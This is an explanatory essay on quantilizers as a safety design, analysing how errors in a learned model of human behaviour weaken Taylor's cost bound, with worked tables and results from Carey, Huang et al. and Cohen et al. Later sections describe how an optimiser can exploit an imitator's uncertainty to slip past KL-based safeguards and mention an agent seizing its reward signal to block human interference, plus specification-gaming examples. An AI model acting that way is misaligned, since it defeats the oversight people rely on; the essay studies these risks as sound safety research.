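# Whether imitation errors make a quantilizer safer or more dangerous

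## What a quantilizer does and why it needs a model of human behaviour

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that chooses at random among the better actions, rather than taking the best one as an ordinary optimising agent would. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, set out the idea in a September 2015 post and in a workshop paper the following year. Her design needs a score for ranking actions. It also needs a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability and should be safe to draw from at random. Taylor's example is human behaviour, where each action gets the probability that a person would take it.

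Nobody can write those probabilities down, so a machine-learning system would have to estimate them from examples, and its estimate would differ from real people's behaviour in some respects. Whether the differences make the agent safer or more dangerous is both a mathematical and a practical question, but there is little practical work on it so far. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry on an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

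### Why maximising a score can go wrong

People who build an AI system can rarely specify everything they want from it, so they specify a proxy utility, a score that captures only part of what they want. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's workshop paper, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market. If the score counts only profit, a plan that earns a large profit but crashes the market scores higher than any plan that earns a little less without crashing it.

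Small versions of this failure are common. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. An agent that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by circling endlessly through one boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved to maximise walking speed grew long legs and fell over. Others exploited errors in the simulated collision mechanics to get free energy.

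The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given a general reason to expect this, quoted in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad. The paper adds that more capable systems can do worse here, because a better search finds more of the loopholes.

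Asking the system for a result that is merely good enough, which economists call satisficing, does not rule out extreme plans. Suppose the instruction is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. Taylor and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, point out that the first plan the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the requirement. Some further constraint has to favour ordinary plans over strange ones, and in a quantilizer the base distribution supplies it.

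### How a quantilizer chooses

The procedure has one setting, a number q between 0 and 1:

1. Rank all the actions by proxy utility, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under the base distribution, and stop when the total reaches q.
3. Draw one action at random from this top portion, keeping the actions in it in proportion to their base probabilities.

The top portion is a fraction of the total probability, not of the number of actions, so a thousand very unlikely actions can take up less of it than one common action. If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability that falls inside the top portion counts.

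Suppose a school club needs money for a trip, and the proxy utility is the amount raised. The invented figures below show the probability of each fundraising method under the base distribution and under each of two quantilizers.

| Method | Amount raised | Base distribution (q = 1) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask members for dues | £200 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Bake sale | £400 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
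| Raffle | £700 | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| Letter to a local sponsor | £1,500 | 4.9% | 49% | 0% |
| Fraudulent charity appeal | £20,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

With q = 1 the top portion is the whole distribution, so the agent just imitates. With q = 0.1 it mostly runs raffles and writes to sponsors, which is better than what people usually do, and it commits fraud one time in a hundred. With q = 0.001 it always commits fraud. As q approaches 0, a quantilizer turns into a maximiser that takes the highest-scoring action the base distribution gives some probability. It never takes an action with a base probability of zero, whatever the value of q.

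A designer who can sample from the base distribution can approximate a quantilizer without listing every possible action. For q = 0.01, they can draw 1,000 actions, score them all, and pick one at random from the best ten.

### The cost bound

In the table, fraud went from 0.1% to 1% when q was 0.1, a tenfold rise. Tenfold is the most that any action can gain at that setting. Everything in the top portion gets its base probability divided by q, an action on the cut-off gets somewhat less, and the rest get nothing. Writing B(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it:

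Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q, for every action a.

Now let c(a) be the cost of the action, meaning whatever harm it does that the proxy utility leaves out. Provided that no cost is negative, one can multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a) c(a).

In this inequality, Taylor's cost bound, the left side is the quantilizer's expected cost and the sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

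If people choose a disastrous action once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws on their behaviour chooses it at most once in 1,000 times. It reaches that rate only if the disaster ranks in the top 1% by proxy utility, and it never picks a disaster that ranks lower. If the disaster scores highest, a maximiser picks it every time. The quantilizer's limit on the disaster's probability rises as q shrinks, and at q = 0.00001 the limit is 1, which gives no protection.

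The result is attractive because the designer never has to know c. The argument works for every non-negative cost function, including costs that nobody has thought of. Not knowing the costs is also the reason to choose this rule over some other blend of imitation and optimisation. If a different strategy made one action 500 times likelier than the base distribution does, the hidden cost could fall entirely on that action, and the strategy's expected cost would then be 500 times the base's. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base's, the designer must therefore make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Under that limit, the designer gets the most proxy utility by raising the best-scoring actions to their maximum probability, in order, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is quantilization.

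Carey identifies a problem with a popular alternative, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to human demonstrations. Such an agent tends to settle on one action. When actions vary continuously, any exact action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit, however heavily the designer weights resemblance.

### What the guarantee assumes

The base distribution must have low expected harm, because a hundredfold increase may be tolerable when the starting amount is small but usually isn't when it is moderate.

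The requirement that costs be non-negative is a substantial restriction because it prevents benefits from offsetting harms. Surgeons kill some patients and save many more, so their work is good on balance, but the deaths counted alone are a large expected cost. A quantilizer that ranked surgical decisions by a poor proxy could keep the decisions that kill, making them up to 1/q times as often, and drop the ones that save. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses that Taylor herself identified, noting that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey analyses the problem by treating true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden remainder. If the remainder can be arbitrarily bad but there is a limit to how good it can be, quantilization gives the best guarantee available. If it can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad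 it can be, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Taylor also lists repetition as a weakness, because the bound covers only one decision. An agent that makes two decisions, each with q = 1/8, can make a particular pair of actions 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely as it would be under two independent draws from the base distribution. Ten decisions at q = 0.1 allow a factor of ten billion, so the guarantee soon becomes worthless if the harm comes from the combination of actions. Treating the whole sequence as one action and quantilizing once restores the factor 1/q. But someone must then estimate how likely people are to carry out whole sequences of actions, which is harder than estimating how likely they are to take single steps.

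### Human behaviour as the base distribution

Safety therefore depends on the base distribution, which Taylor and colleagues call the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from the distribution has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. Random keystrokes might be safe, but even the top 1% of them would be unlikely to solve the task.

Human behaviour is a natural candidate for the base distribution because people solve problems and, on most days, do so without catastrophe. MIRI describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, and gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer. One way to cut cancer rates is to spread another fatal disease that kills people first. This plan may score highly, but people hardly ever act on such plans, so a quantilizer will hardly ever choose one. The same reasoning applies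 to a subtler worry, that a mild agent might build a ruthless maximiser and hand the job over to it. If this is rare in the base distribution, it stays fairly rare in the quantilizer. The idea of comparing a system with some "natural" distribution to keep it away from edge cases appears in an earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, on which Taylor built.

The ceiling applies to good actions too. If one person in a million would find the right solution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. The design therefore gives up most of what a very capable system could do beyond human practice, and has to rely on the rare good ideas people already have.

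The distribution of human actions is also not clearly defined. A perfect predictor of one person in one exact situation might put nearly all its probability on a single action, which would leave a quantilizer nothing to select from. The variation has to come either from many different people facing the same problem or from one person in slightly different circumstances, such as with other thoughts in mind or the options in another order. Both approaches give usable distributions, but the two distributions may differ.

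The probabilities of human actions can't be observed directly, and only samples are available. Carey notes this as a source of error in his own experiments, where the largest set of demonstrations held 3,835 recorded runs of a simulated hopping robot. Suppose people did something disastrous once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 3,835 runs would contain about 0.04 disasters on average, so it would almost certainly contain none and look the same as a sample from people who never did anything disastrous. A learning system has to fill in these rare cases by generalising, and it can get them wrong. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues listed robust imitation of humans as a separate research problem and asked for a training method with a statistical guarantee of good answers. In a later discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one contributor still called training a quantilizer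 an open problem.

### Two distributions and four errors

The human distribution, H, gives the true probability that the trusted people would take each action. The imitation model, M, is a learned estimate of H, and a working quantilizer would draw from M. Language models are the obvious candidates for M today, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote.

Researchers who compare such models with people report four kinds of error. Variance compression means a model's answers to a question vary less than human answers do. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which the model gives one or a few answers nearly every time. Hyper-accuracy means a simulated person answers correctly or makes the optimal choice more often than real people do. An inhuman output is an answer or action that no one or almost no one in the human comparison group produces.

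M can give some actions less probability than H does and others more. The shortfall is missing probability, and the excess is extra probability. On a simple view, missing probability reduces only capability, while extra probability reduces safety. When M leaves out something that people do, the quantilizer loses an option, perhaps its best one, but gains no new way to do harm. When M adds something that people would not do, there is no human record to suggest that it is safe, and the quantilizer will rank it highly whenever its proxy utility is high. Taylor's bound still holds, but it limits the quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times that of M, rather than that of H.

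## What missing and extra probability do to the cost bound

Turning a guarantee about the imitation model, M, into one about human behaviour, H, requires knowing how far M's probabilities can exceed H's.

### The bound in terms of human behaviour

Let R, the probability ratio, be the largest value of M(a)/H(a) over all actions. Then M(a) ≤ R × H(a) for every action, and the quantilizer's own rule gives Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q. Together:

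Q(a) ≤ (R/q) × H(a), for every action a.

Multiplying by the cost of each action and adding up, as in Taylor's original argument, gives:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (R/q) × expected cost of human behaviour.

A perfect model has R = 1, which gives the original bound. Any other model has a larger R, because both sets of probabilities sum to one, so if M is lower than H on some actions, it must be higher on others.

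Suppose people take a disastrous action once in 100,000 times, M takes it once in 1,000 times, and no other action has a larger ratio. Then R is 100. At q = 0.01, the limit on how often the quantilizer takes the action rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

An error like this barely affects the usual measures of accuracy. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) describe a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, each with a number called its order. KL divergence has order 1, and the logarithm of R has infinite order. The measures never decrease as the order rises, so the KL divergence of M from H can't exceed ln R, but it can be far smaller. In the disaster example, if M keeps all the other actions in their human proportions, the KL divergence is about 0.004 nats and ln R is 4.6. KL divergence is an average over everything M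 does, so an action that M takes once in 1,000 times contributes little to it.

No analysis can improve the bound without further assumptions about costs, because all the hidden cost might fall on the action whose probability rises most. A theorem that Carey credits to Taylor implies that a learned model can at best match the true human distribution by this measure.

Small errors also multiply when an action has many parts. A language model writes a plan one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If M could make each of 1,000 tokens up to 1% likelier than a person would, it could make a whole plan up to 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, times likelier. This is an upper limit because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a model can still be very accurate on each token and have a large R for whole plans.

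### Actions that no person takes

If H gives an action zero probability and M gives it positive probability, R is infinite and there is no finite bound. This is Carey's Theorem 6b. The proof uses a hidden cost that is zero for every action except the one people never take, whose cost can be arbitrarily large. The expected cost of human behaviour is still zero, so nothing in the human record rules out this cost function. A strategy with any chance of taking the action therefore has no limit on its expected cost, however small that chance is, because the action's cost can be made larger to compensate.

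*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilizers to a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, offers one interpretation of this result. It treats the human distribution as marking the region where the proxy utility is well behaved, and assumes only that the unknown cost has a limited average under that distribution. Actions outside the region don't count toward the average, so the assumption doesn't limit their cost.

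In many tasks the possible damage does have a limit. Suppose no action can cost more than C, and let e be the total extra probability, meaning M(a) − H(a) summed over all the actions where M exceeds H. Moving a share e of the probability onto other actions can raise the expected cost by at most C × e. So:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (human expected cost + C × e) / q.

In the disaster example, e is 0.00099. If the disaster costs C and nothing else has a cost, the human expected cost is 0.00001C and the bound is 0.1C, which matches the one-in-ten chance found above.

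This version still holds when M assigns probability to actions that people never take, but it is informative only when e is smaller than q, because the expected cost can't exceed C in any case. At q = 0.01, M must misplace less than 1% of its probability in total. An inequality given by Van Erven and Harremoës implies that e is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Guaranteeing e ≤ 0.001 this way requires a KL divergence of no more than two millionths of a nat. The real e can be much lower than this limit (which is about 0.04 in the disaster example), but a designer who knows only the KL divergence can't count on that.

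The two bounds also combine. Use a ratio R₀ for most actions, and charge the full cost C for the rest, whose total probability under M is δ:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (R₀ × human expected cost + C × δ) / q.

This helps when a few freak outputs make R infinite and M is otherwise close to people.

All three bounds divide the model's errors by q because the selection comes after the learning. Carey built quantilizers in the reverse order, first picking the best human demonstrations and then training a model to imitate them. Extra probability then adds at most C × e′ to the expected cost, with no division by q, where e′ is the extra probability compared with the selected demonstrations. But the top 1% of 3,835 recorded runs is only about 38 runs, and a model trained on so few would probably have a much larger error.

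### Whether missing probability is harmless

Missing probability can add risk as well as remove options. Suppose M has learned everything about the school club's fundraising except the members' dues and the bake sales. Those two methods raise the least money, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would never have picked them. But they made up 80% of what people did, and M's probabilities still have to sum to one, so each remaining method becomes five times as likely.

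| Method | People (H) | Model without dues and bake sales (M) | Quantilizer on H, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer on M, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask members for dues | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bake sale | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raffle | 15% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Letter to a local sponsor | 4.9% | 24.5% | 49% | 95% |
| Fraudulent charity appeal | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

Fraud has risen from 1% to 5%, even though M has added no new method. The low-scoring methods mattered because they filled the lower ranks, so the top 10% included more than the most extreme things people do.

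If M drops a share r of human behaviour and keeps the rest in proportion, the probability of each remaining action rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r), and R equals that factor. Selecting the top fraction q also drops some behaviour and scales up the rest, by a factor of 1/q, so the two factors multiply. If a model drops 90% of human behaviour and the quantilizer then selects from the top 1%, an action can become 1,000 times as likely as it is among humans. The bound is ten times weaker than it would be with a perfect model.

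The effect on the real cost depends on which actions M dropped. If the missing 90% of the probability was on the cautious actions that harm nobody, M's expected cost is ten times the human expected cost, but if M dropped a representative mixture, its expected cost stays the same. If a model of the club dropped only the fraudulent appeal, its R would be 1.001 and its quantilizer would never commit fraud.

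A designer who knows r can restore the original bound by raising q to q/(1 − r), as long as this is at most 1. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer on the club's incomplete model behaves exactly like the original one with q = 0.1. But r is hard to know. The original bound also holds if the imitator uses the missing probability to do nothing or ask a person, instead of giving it to other actions.

The simple view is mathematically false, but it is partly right about the size of the effects. If M loses some human behaviour and keeps the rest in proportion, it has to lose 99% before the bound weakens by a factor of 100. In the disaster example, moving less than 0.1% of the probability onto one rare action weakened the bound by the same factor. Missing and extra probability are always equal in total, and the damage depends on where the extra probability lands. It does little harm on actions that many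 people already take. If 30% of people would give a particular answer, even a fully collapsed model that always gives that answer has an R of only 3.3, and no choice of q can push the ratio higher.

All of this assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Missing probability becomes more serious when hidden effects have no limit in either direction. The guarantee then holds only for exact imitation, where q = 1 and M equals H, so neither missing nor extra probability is safe. Carey proves this in his Theorem 10 by pairing an action that the agent takes too often with one that it takes too rarely. The first might do enormous harm and the second enormous good, so that they balance out when people do both. A model that learned surgeons' bold operations better than their precautions would be in roughly this position.

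### A worked case with bell curves

A standard example shows how R behaves when a model is narrower than people or has a different average. Suppose actions lie on a line, with the proxy utility rising along it, and human actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M is also normal, with mean m and standard deviation s. At any point x the ratio of M to H is:

(1/s) × exp(x²/2 − (x − m)²/(2s²)).

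When s is below 1, this has its highest value at x = m/(1 − s²), and substituting that back in gives:

R = (1/s) × exp(m² / (2(1 − s²))).

A model with the right average and half the human spread (m = 0, s = 0.5) has R = 2. R grows quickly as the average rises, to 3.9 at m = 1, about 29 at m = 2 and about 800 at m = 3. At m = 2, the model's typical action scores better than about 98% of people's, which is an extreme version of hyper-accuracy.

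Less intuitively, R can increase as s approaches the human spread. With m = 2 and s = 0.9, R is about 41,000, compared with 29 for the much narrower model, because the wider model's upper tail reaches further into the region where people become very rare. R is infinite if M is at all wider than people, or if it has the same spread but a different average.

However, very unlikely events can make R infinite. For example, when m = 0 and s = 1.1, M's density is at most 8 times H's between −5 and 5, and M's probability of falling outside that range is about 5.5 in a million. At q = 0.01, the combined bound is therefore 800 times the human expected cost, plus 0.00055C. This bound is finite even though R is infinite, but it is weaker than the bound of 100 times the human expected cost that a perfect model would give.

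R can also overstate the risk of a narrow model. With m = 0 and s = 0.5, the ratio of 2 occurs in the middle of the distribution, but the quantilizer picks from the top. Only the ratio among the actions it can pick affects its behaviour.

| Base distribution | q | Lowest score picked | Limit on the increase over H (R/q) | Largest actual increase over H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (m = 0, s = 1) | 0.01 | 2.33 | 100 | 100 |
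| Narrow model (m = 0, s = 0.5) | 0.01 | 1.16 | 200 | 26 |
| Narrow model, smaller q | 0.0000016 | 2.33 | 1.2 million | 360 |
| Narrow, shifted model (m = 2, s = 0.5) | 0.01 | 3.16 | 2,900 | 2,000 |

At q = 0.01, the narrow model's quantilizer is more conservative than the human one, even though its guarantee looks twice as bad. It picks actions that score above 1.16, which about 12% of people would reach, and makes none of them more than 26 times as likely as people do. It is also less capable, with an average score of 1.3. A quantilizer that drew on real people with q = 0.038 would have the same limit of 26 and average about 2.2.

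### Lowering q to regain lost capability

A designer who sees those scores will be tempted to lower q. To pick only actions above 2.33, the level that the top 1% of people reach, the designer of the narrow model needs a q of about 1.6 in a million. If M really is a normal distribution, this is less risky than such a small q suggests. The quantilizer makes an action at most about 360 times as likely as it is among people, compared with 100 times for a quantilizer on real people that picks from the same range. The R/q bound is 1.2 million because it uses the ratio in the middle of the distribution, although the quantilizer picks only from the far end.

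The calculation works only if M follows the bell curve out to events that it produces about once in 600,000 draws. Suppose M also gives a probability of one in 100,000 to an output that no person would produce, and this output gets the highest score. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks it once in 1,000 times. At q = 1.6 in a million, the output's probability is larger than q, so the quantilizer picks nothing else. Even if its probability were only one in ten million, the quantilizer would pick it 6% of the time. M's narrowness did little harm by itself, but it led the designer to choose a q so small that tiny amounts of extra probability decide the outcome.

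*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building quantilizers from language models, makes a similar argument without the bell curves. It proposes training a model on human text and prompting it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task. Drawing once gives roughly what such a person would do. Drawing many times and keeping the best might produce the work of a better biologist than any alive today, but it might also produce the work of a deceptive AI posing as one. Unlikely characters of both kinds become more common in the selection as q falls. The post also objects to how much sampling this takes. In the bell-curve example, the designer would have to draw and score about 600,000 actions for each one that reaches the human top 1%, whereas drawing from people would take about 100.

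One commenter on the post expects this statistical trade-off to matter little and thinks the greater danger is that the training distribution was never safe. We can compare these two concerns using the capped bound, whose two terms are the human expected cost and C times the extra probability. If the trusted people cause a disaster costing C once in 100,000 times, the first term is larger only when M's total extra probability is below one in 100,000. That seems hard for a learned model to achieve. The commenter may still be right in practice, because text from unvetted people can itself add extra probability relative to the trusted group.

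Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give a more general analysis in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They study a common method that draws N answers from a base model and returns the one that an imperfect reward model scores highest. The method makes no answer more than N times as likely as the base model does, so N corresponds to 1/q. They prove that, under a strict condition on the base model, the method can get close to the best possible result if N is well chosen. They also prove that its results get worse once N is too large. In their test on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

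Missing probability matters here because the condition concerns coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to good answers. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient, K, which is the ideal system's probability for an answer divided by the base model's, averaged over the ideal system's answers. They show that for any selection method there are cases where it falls short of the ideal by at least ¼ × ε × √K, where ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error. With an error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this shortfall is 0.05 when K is 100 and 0.5 when K is 10,000. For the narrow bell curve with s = 0.5, with the human top 1% as the ideal, K is infinite, although R is only 2. A model can do well on one measure and terribly on the other because M's probabilities are in the numerator of R but the denominator of K.

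Results also decline at large N because the error ε is an average over the base model's ordinary answers. It barely reflects the reward model's accuracy on answers that turn up once in 600,000 draws, and at a very small q only those answers are left. Huang and colleagues propose a different selection rule that stops pushing up the proxy score beyond a set point, and they prove that its results don't decline as N grows. A quantilizer's designer can do something similar by not lowering q any further and accepting the loss of capability.

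For some tasks that loss is nearly total. Taylor's example is a Sudoku puzzle that a person and an AI can both solve, but the AI can't solve it the way the person does. An imitation model trained on the person's way of filling in the grid will usually get the puzzle wrong. If it produces the correct grid once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets it right at most once in 10,000. Setting q to one in a million would let the quantilizer solve the puzzle but would remove almost all of the safety guarantee. The designer could instead replace the cap on the probability ratio with a softer penalty, such as one on KL divergence. The agent might then solve the puzzle, but it could do so by making some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than M does, so there would be little assurance that it used a human method.

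Taylor suggested that the person may also have to change. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a three-player game for doing this. A human operator always performs the task, and tries to make the work look like the AI's. The AI tries to produce work that looks like the human's, and a second AI system tries to tell the two apart. If the game goes well, the human settles on a method that the AI can copy, and the AI learns to do the task without being trained to maximise a score. The human's change of method moves H towards something M can represent, which reduces the missing probability without lowering q.

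With this method, the AI learns only what both players can do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart, which may be much less than either can do alone. If the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the pair can't move at all. The human also has to understand the evaluator's judgements well enough to adapt to them, and running the game takes a lot of human labour.

### From a broken guarantee to actual harm

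Carey's Theorem 6b applies to the worst cost function consistent with the human record, and the real cost function may be less harmful. An extra action can do damage through a quantilizer only if it is costly and scores well enough to be among the actions the quantilizer samples from.

Suppose M gives a total probability of 0.001 to actions that no person takes, and one in ten of these is harmful, whatever its score. With q = 0.01, there are three simple cases:

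- If all the inhuman actions score badly, the quantilizer never picks one, and it is safer than plain imitation.
- If their scores are spread like those of M's other actions, 1% of them reach the top 1%. The quantilizer then picks a harmful one once in 10,000 times, exactly as often as M does.
- If they all score in the top 1%, the quantilizer picks one of them one time in ten, and a harmful one once in 100 times.

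The quantilizer therefore amplifies inhuman actions by 1/q only if they score well. Garbled text usually doesn't, because almost any sensible score puts it near the bottom. A wrong Sudoku grid also scores too low to be selected, even if no person would have written it. A correct answer that few people would find does score well, but it may be harmless, or even just what the designer wanted. The dangerous actions are those that score well because the proxy utility overrates them.

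Selecting actions by an imperfect score makes overrated ones more common than in a random draw. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates this with a basketball team chosen by height. Taller players do tend to be better, but a coach who expects the tallest to be as good as the general trend predicts will tend to be disappointed. The same happens when a quantilizer ranks human actions, but the human expected cost limits how much hidden cost the selected actions can bring, because it already includes the cost of overrated actions that people take regularly. This limit doesn't cover overrated actions that only M takes, since they add nothing to the human expected cost.

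## Why learning from human data adds actions people would not take

It therefore matters how readily learning produces actions that M takes but people don't. The usual way of training an imitation model penalizes it heavily for leaving out actions people take, but only lightly for including actions they don't.

### What predictive training penalises

Most imitation models, including language models, learn by prediction. Training presents recorded human behaviour and adjusts the model to make that behaviour more probable. Given plenty of data, this minimises

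KL(H‖M) = Σ H(a) × ln(H(a) / M(a)).

The KL divergence in the previous section had M first. Here H comes first, so H(a) weights every term. If M gives zero probability to an action people take, the sum is infinite. An action people never take adds nothing to the sum, however probable M makes it. Putting probability on such an action increases the sum only by leaving less for the actions people do take.

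Suppose M behaves like a person 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time takes an arbitrary action that no person would take. M then gives every human action 0.99 times its true probability, so the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the arbitrary actions outscore everything people do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks one of them.

Omissions of a similar size increase the loss much more. A model that gave 1% of human behaviour only a thousandth of its proper probability would have a loss of about 0.06 nats, and one that gave the same 1% zero probability would have an infinite loss. In the earlier disaster example, where M takes an action once in 1,000 times and people take it once in 100,000, the loss is about 0.0009 nats, roughly the same as from giving a fair coin a 52% chance of heads.

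Training still reduces extra probability, because a model that matches H exactly has the lowest possible loss. Over a million examples, 1% of arbitrary behaviour adds about 10,000 nats to the total loss, which is a strong training signal. But one part in a million adds only 1 nat, which is negligible compared with the model's other errors. As a rule of thumb, training on n examples does almost nothing to reduce extra probability much smaller than 1/n. A designer who sets q that low is selecting from the part of M that training has hardly affected.

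Putting M first reverses which error is penalised more. Under KL(M‖H), a model that drops 1% of human behaviour and keeps the rest in proportion has a loss of 0.01 nats, while a model that gives any probability to an action no person would take has an infinite loss. This objective seems better for a quantilizer, but it is hard to use because the designer would need to know how likely a person is to take each action the model proposes. A record of human behaviour can't provide that probability for actions it doesn't include.

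Even a learner that reasons well can give too much probability to an action. Suppose it faces a situation that no one in the data has faced, and it assigns a 99% chance that people would do one thing and a 1% chance that they would do another. The forecast with the lowest expected loss gives the second action 1%. If people would never do it, M gives it 1% too much probability, though the learner made no mistake it could have detected.

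### What an optimiser can do with the learner's doubt

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study how an agent can exploit this kind of doubt. Their agent maximises a score while keeping its KL divergence from an imitation model below a limit, a common safeguard when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. A quantilizer's KL divergence is also limited. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as M does, so KL(Q‖M) is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01.

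Their Proposition 1 shows that the agent and the person can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the agent is infinitely far from the person. The proof uses a single action that the person never takes and that the imitator and the agent each take 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's is 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. The imitator's error is enough to cause this, without any optimisation by the agent.

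Theorem 1 concerns an idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. A hypothesis is a program that gives probabilities for the next action, and each program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler ones count for more. As data comes in, the learner shifts weight towards programs that predicted it well. This is Solomonoff induction, a standard mathematical ideal of prediction that no real computer can carry out. The argument runs as follows:

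1. Choose an event that has never happened in the data and is easy to describe, such as the first power cut in a particular building.
2. Take any program that predicts the trusted people well. Write a rival that makes identical predictions until the event happens and afterwards predicts the actions of an agent getting a near-maximal score.
3. The rival is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code describes the event, the score and how near to the maximum to get, and includes a search procedure of fixed length. The rival's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
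4. All the data comes from before the event, when the two programs agreed, so no amount of it changes the ratio between their weights.
5. Every program has such a rival. When the event happens, the rivals together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same maximising behaviour.

The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximiser gives it. An agent can switch to maximising after the event and stay within Δ bits (about 0.69Δ nats) of the imitator, even if the trusted people would never behave like that. Cohen and colleagues regard near-maximal scores as a danger sign because the score is imperfect. For example, an agent that receives its reward as a signal might get the most reward by seizing control of the signal and preventing people from interfering.

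More data helps little. The number of examples doesn't appear in the bound on the agent's divergence, and it matters only because simple events stop being new once they have happened. Proposition 2 concerns the simplest event that hasn't happened yet but eventually will. The complexity of that event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. The proof uses events such as the clock reaching a certain step, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. However, the event can be arbitrarily far in the future, so an agent that runs for a year may never reach it. The practical version of the claim is weaker but plausible because, according to the paper, developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

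### How far the theorem reaches

The inequality in the last step also applies directly to a quantilizer that selects whole plans. If the maximising plans rank at the top, the quantilizer picks one of them with probability at least min(1, 2^−Δ/q).

| Extra bits (Δ) | Imitator's minimum probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Quantilizer, q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100% |
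| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^28 | 1 in 10^24 |

A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text, and a program that described an event and a score would probably need more. For a quantilizer that makes a single selection with a moderate q, the theorem therefore guarantees the maximising plans only a negligible probability. The theorem sets only a minimum, so the learner may give them more probability for other reasons.

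Agents with a KL limit are more exposed, because developers often set the limit per token, so the total allowance grows with each token. At 0.1 nats per token, it passes 100 bits after about 700 tokens. Repeated quantilization has the same weakness, since each decision at q = 0.01 can use up to 6.6 bits and 16 decisions could cover the whole 100. Later decisions also need fewer bits, because the imitator uses the agent's earlier actions as evidence of how this person behaves. Once the agent has started to act as the rival program predicts, the imitator assigns more probability to further actions of that kind.

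Choosing another measure of distance can make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the designer limits this distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the score, even when the imitator is perfect. The agent can shift all the probability the limit allows onto the best-scoring action, however rare that action is among people. A quantilizer can't do this, because its limit applies to each action separately.

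It is less certain that any of this applies to neural networks. The paper cites an argument by the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever that networks generalise well because they roughly share the ideal learner's preference for short programs. But a trained network is one set of weights, not a weighted mixture of every program, so it need not assign 2^−Δ of its probability to maximising behaviour. It could assign much less, or much more if training has left it with unusual tendencies. In the paper's experiment with a language model, the agent exploited simple behaviour to which the imitator still gave non-negligible probability, but the experiment didn't test whether near-maximal behaviour is generally simple.

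Step 4 applies best to other learners because it doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. No learner can use data from before an event to choose between hypotheses that differ only after it. A network's choice depends on its built-in tendencies, and predictive training doesn't push its probabilities to zero. The output layer of a standard language model can't produce a zero anyway, since it gives every possible token a positive probability.

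### An imitator that never exceeds the human probability

A learner can deal with the same doubt by leaving some probability unassigned. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps a shortlist of plausible models of the person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to act instead.

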